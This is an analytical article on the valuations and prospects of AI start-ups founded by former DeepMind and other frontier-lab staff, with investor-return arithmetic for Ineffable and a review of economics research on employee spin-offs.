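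A company whose main asset is its people can lose that asset quickly. Former OpenAI executive Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, raised about $2 billion in seed funding in July 2025. Fortune (2026) reported a series of departures the following January. By August, four co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Neolab Wild West* that backers of such companies must hold their shares for five to seven years before they see any commercial signal. They work for NEA, a venture firm that prefers specialised laboratories and owns part of Cusp.ai, so they have a reason to criticise the generalists. Yann LeCun has the opposite interest, because his AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion. But at a Paris conference in June, he too warned of a "big bubble explosion" if AI companies can't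 cut their costs fast enough (Fortune, 2026).

### How much Ineffable would have to be worth

Suppose an investor pays $51 million for 1% of Ineffable at the Cooley valuation of $5.1 billion. The investor wants to get back three times the money on average, or $153 million, and thinks the company has a 10% chance of success and will otherwise be worth nothing. If the company succeeds, the stake must therefore be worth ten times $153 million, or $1.53 billion. If later rounds dilute the stake from 1% to 0.7%, the whole company must be worth about $219 billion.

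The general formula is:

value needed = valuation × target multiple ÷ (chance of success × share of the holding left after dilution)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value needed if Ineffable succeeds |
|---|---|
| Base case | $219bn |
| 20% chance of success | $109bn |
| 5% chance of success | $437bn |
| 50% dilution | $306bn |
| 75% dilution | $612bn |
| Target of twice the money | $146bn |
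| Target of five times the money | $364bn |
| Investors recover half their money after a failure | $186bn |
| Investors recover all their money after a failure | $153bn |

Dilution of 30% may be optimistic for a laboratory that needs a lot of computing. Eric Schmidt's percentage of Anthropic, for example, may have fallen by more than three-quarters since 2021. The target of three times the money is reasonable for a risky investment that is hard to sell, since it works out at about 17% a year over seven years.

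Nobody knows the chance of success, and the chance an investor needs depends heavily on how much they think a successful company would be worth. An investor who expects success to mean another Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion, needs only about a 1.5% chance to hit the same target. One who expects another Mistral, worth about $25 billion in September 2026, needs an 87% chance, because the shares would return only about 3.4 times the money after 30% dilution.

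Joshi and colleagues report that the best-rated tenth of listed software companies trade at about 15 to 18 times their expected revenue for the next year. At those multiples, a company valued at $219 billion would need expected annual revenue of $12 billion to $15 billion. Axios reported in November 2025 that Anthropic expected to reach annualized revenue of $9 billion by the end of that year, more than four years after its founding.

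The base case is harder to meet when many laboratories make the same bet. Radical counts more than 40, which have raised $40 billion. If investors bought an average of a fifth of each, the base case requires the group to become worth about $860 billion, or four winners to become worth about $215 billion each. By Joshi and colleagues' figures, all the AI research laboratories outside the "frontier generalist" category were together worth only about $108 billion in June 2026.

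### Whether DeepMind alumni are a special case

Investors have paid similar prices for people from other laboratories. In 2026, venture capitalists had already put $18.8 billion into AI start-ups founded since the start of 2025, according to Dealroom figures reported by CNBC and cited in dev.ua's *Top developers at Meta, Google, and OpenAI are leaving en masse*, which appeared after Ineffable's April round. Claw Times, also citing CNBC, reports $27.9 billion in all of 2025 for companies launched since 2024.

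Ineffable, AMI Labs, Recursive and Humans& had raised about $3.1 billion by then. If Dealroom counted all four, companies with a founder from DeepMind received about 17% of the $18.8 billion. Ineffable and Recursive alone account for less than 9%. Having a founder from DeepMind therefore doesn't explain most of the boom.

PitchBook found much the same in 2025, when Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection each raised $2 billion and together took 18% of the money in the emerging technology deals it tracks. Of the three, only Reflection has founders from DeepMind. AI companies attracted $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital, according to the OECD (2026). The $14 billion that alumni companies raised over five years is about 5% of what AI companies raised in 2025 alone.

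DeepMind stands out for the number of founders it produces. Radical counts more than 40 founders from DeepMind among the new laboratories, more than from the other three frontier laboratories combined. Keenable's census ranked OpenAI first, but it counted companies that had raised more than $10 million, so the two rankings measure different things. Radical co-led Discovery Loop's seed round and has backed Latent Labs, so it has reason to think well of DeepMind's alumni.

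Having worked for a famous company generally seems to help founders raise money. In 2024 the venture firm Accel and Dealroom examined 221 generative AI companies in Europe and Israel. About a quarter had founders who had worked at DeepMind or one of five American technology giants, but the share was 38% among the 40 best-funded companies and 60% among the top ten, according to Newsio (2024). Investors may have picked better founders or just better-known ones, and it isn't possible to tell which from funding totals.

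### How the alumni companies have done

Inflection is the clearest example of what investors get when a start-up's staff leave. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of about $4 billion. Nine months later Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the staff. The Information reported that Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and that investors in the $1.3 billion round would get back 1.1 times their money and earlier investors 1.5 times.

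Returning 1.1 times $1.3 billion would take $1.43 billion, more than twice the reported payment, so either Inflection had a lot of unspent money or some investors, perhaps including Microsoft, did not share in the payout. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

Inflection's investors had some protection because a large company wanted to hire its famous founders. In the table above, the value needed falls from $219 billion to $153 billion if investors recover all their money after a failure. Radical warns that deals like Inflection's can leave investors with little, and that fewer buyers remain because most big technology companies already have partners.

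Mistral and Harvey have revenue, so investors can at least check their valuations against sales. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2026 that he expected revenue of more than €1 billion for the year. If he is right, the September valuation of €21 billion was about 21 times revenue. Press reports put Harvey's annual recurring revenue at about $190 million at the end of 2025, when investors valued the company at $8 billion, or about 42 times that revenue. Investors in both companies are counting on a lot of growth.

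Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind and founded Reflection in March 2024, and the company unveiled its first model, Beam, about two and a half years later, in October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that, in the company's own tests, Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July that already had a successor. Marshall (2026) notes in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Beam trails the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working on a command line.

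Beam's advantage is supposed to be cost. Reflection says the model needs a third to a quarter of the computing that rival models use. Pogorelec (2026) reports this claim alongside Beam's weaker coding scores in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*. Lower costs could matter a great deal to businesses, and a first model only a few months behind is a respectable result. It is less impressive for a company that Laskin said was worth $25 billion in April, six months before its first release. Reflection has also agreed to buy $7.3 billion of computing from SpaceX and Nebius, so it will need much more money than the $2 billion it raised in 2025.

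The companies with the best commercial results have some of the weakest ties to DeepMind. Harvey's chief executive is a lawyer, and two of Mistral's three founders came from Meta. Of the three companies that passed the strictest test of DeepMind origins, Inflection lost its founders to Microsoft, Reflection has one model that trails its competitors, and Ineffable has published no results. So far there is little sign that closer ties to DeepMind lead to a better business, though three companies are too few to prove much and Ineffable is only a year old.

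### Research on companies that former employees founded

Economists have studied similar companies in older industries. Steven Klepper's *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital of the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2007) traced the origins of 725 companies that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. Companies founded by former employees of other car makers tended to survive longer than inexperienced newcomers. The leading car makers also produced more of these spin-offs, and better ones.

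In *Knowledge Transfer through Inheritance* (2004), Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues looked for the reason in the disk drive industry. They compared each parent company's technical and market know-how with the later performance of spin-offs founded by its staff. Parents with more know-how had spin-offs that were more capable and more likely to survive. Parents that were strong in both technology and marketing produced fewer spin-offs than those strong in only one. DeepMind before 2023 fits that pattern fairly well, since it had excellent research but few products of its own.

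*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2005) studied where the founders of American venture-backed start-ups had worked between 1986 and 1999. It tested whether founders mostly learn from entrepreneurial employers or mostly leave bureaucratic ones that won't fund their ideas. The companies that produced the most founders were in Silicon Valley and Massachusetts and had once relied on venture capital themselves, which supports the idea that founders benefit from what they learn and the networks they build at such companies. But the study measured who obtained venture funding, so it can't show whether the investors chose well.

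None of these studies assigned people to employers at random, and a good employer may hire people who would have succeeded anyway. Suppose very able founders succeed 30% of the time and others 5%, wherever they worked before. If half of the founders from one laboratory are very able, 17.5% of their start-ups will succeed. If only a tenth of founders from elsewhere are very able, 7.5% of their start-ups will succeed. The laboratory's alumni would then succeed more than twice as often as other founders without having learned anything there.

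The decision to leave is also a form of selection. Campbell, Ganco and colleagues (2012), in *Who Leaves, Where To, and Why Worry?*, used American census data on legal services. High earners were less likely than low earners to leave their firms, but those who did leave were more likely to join or start a new firm than to move to an established one. If pay reflects ability, new firms attract unusually able people, and part of the firms' success comes from that ability rather than from what those people learned at their old employer.

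Investors may not care whether DeepMind trained good founders or just hired them, as long as its name helps identify them. The difference matters more when they choose which alumni to back. Someone who spent ten years at DeepMind should be a much better bet than a former intern if founders benefit mainly from its training. But if DeepMind is mainly good at hiring, the intern's acceptance is already useful evidence of ability.

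Even talented researchers may do worse without their old employer's resources. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) followed star Wall Street stock analysts and found that their performance usually fell when they changed firms. Those who moved with colleagues showed no significant fall. Stock analysis is very different from AI research, but the result somewhat supports Silver's decision to rebuild part of his old team.

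Alumni can also be better founders and still be poor investments. In the arithmetic above, doubling Ineffable's chance of success from 10% to 20% halves the value it needs to reach. But if investors pay twice the valuation because they recognise the founder's name, that value returns to $219 billion.
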